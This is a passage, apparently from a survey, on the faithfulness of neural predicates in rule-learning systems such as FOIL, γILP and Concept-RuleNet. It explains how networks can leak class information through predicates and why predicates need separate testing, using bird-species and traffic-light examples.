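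Rules with true-or-false predicates prevent this kind of leakage, because 0.9 and 0.8 both become "true". But a network could still encode the species in eight of the 112 predicates, since eight true-or-false values have 256 combinations, enough to give each of CUB's 200 species its own code. Numerical thresholds allow the first kind of leakage again. If FOIL can learn "yellow crown score above 0.85", it can separate the two species in the example, and the clause will still look like a statement about crowns.

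Training from the class labels alone creates a different risk, because wrong predicates can give right answers. For example, a system for deciding when a car should stop might use the rule "there is a red light, or there is a pedestrian". If the network learns to report a red light when it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian when it sees a red light, the rule still gives the right answer, so more training on "stop" and "go" will not correct the mistake. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the predicates in a new rule, such as "sound the horn if there is a pedestrian".

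γILP avoids having to name its clusters in advance, and three language models agreed on the names afterwards. Their agreement shows that the objects in a cluster are easy to describe. It doesn't show that the cluster contains every object that fits the description, or that the rule is right, since they agreed about the incomplete two-pairs rule as well. In Concept-RuleNet, the vision-language model returns a probability for any predicate it receives, so even "high demand for housing" gets a score.

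People therefore have to test the predicates separately from the rule, on images labeled with the right answer for each predicate. As a further check, they can blur the part of the bird that a predicate names, as Saralajew and colleagues did.

Some predicates are easier to check because they come with marks on the image, such as HEPHA's boxes and BEAL's outlines. A doctor who sees an outline in the wrong place can reject the measurement without knowing how the network produced it. An ornithologist who gets only a score for "yellow crown" can't see which part of the image it came from.
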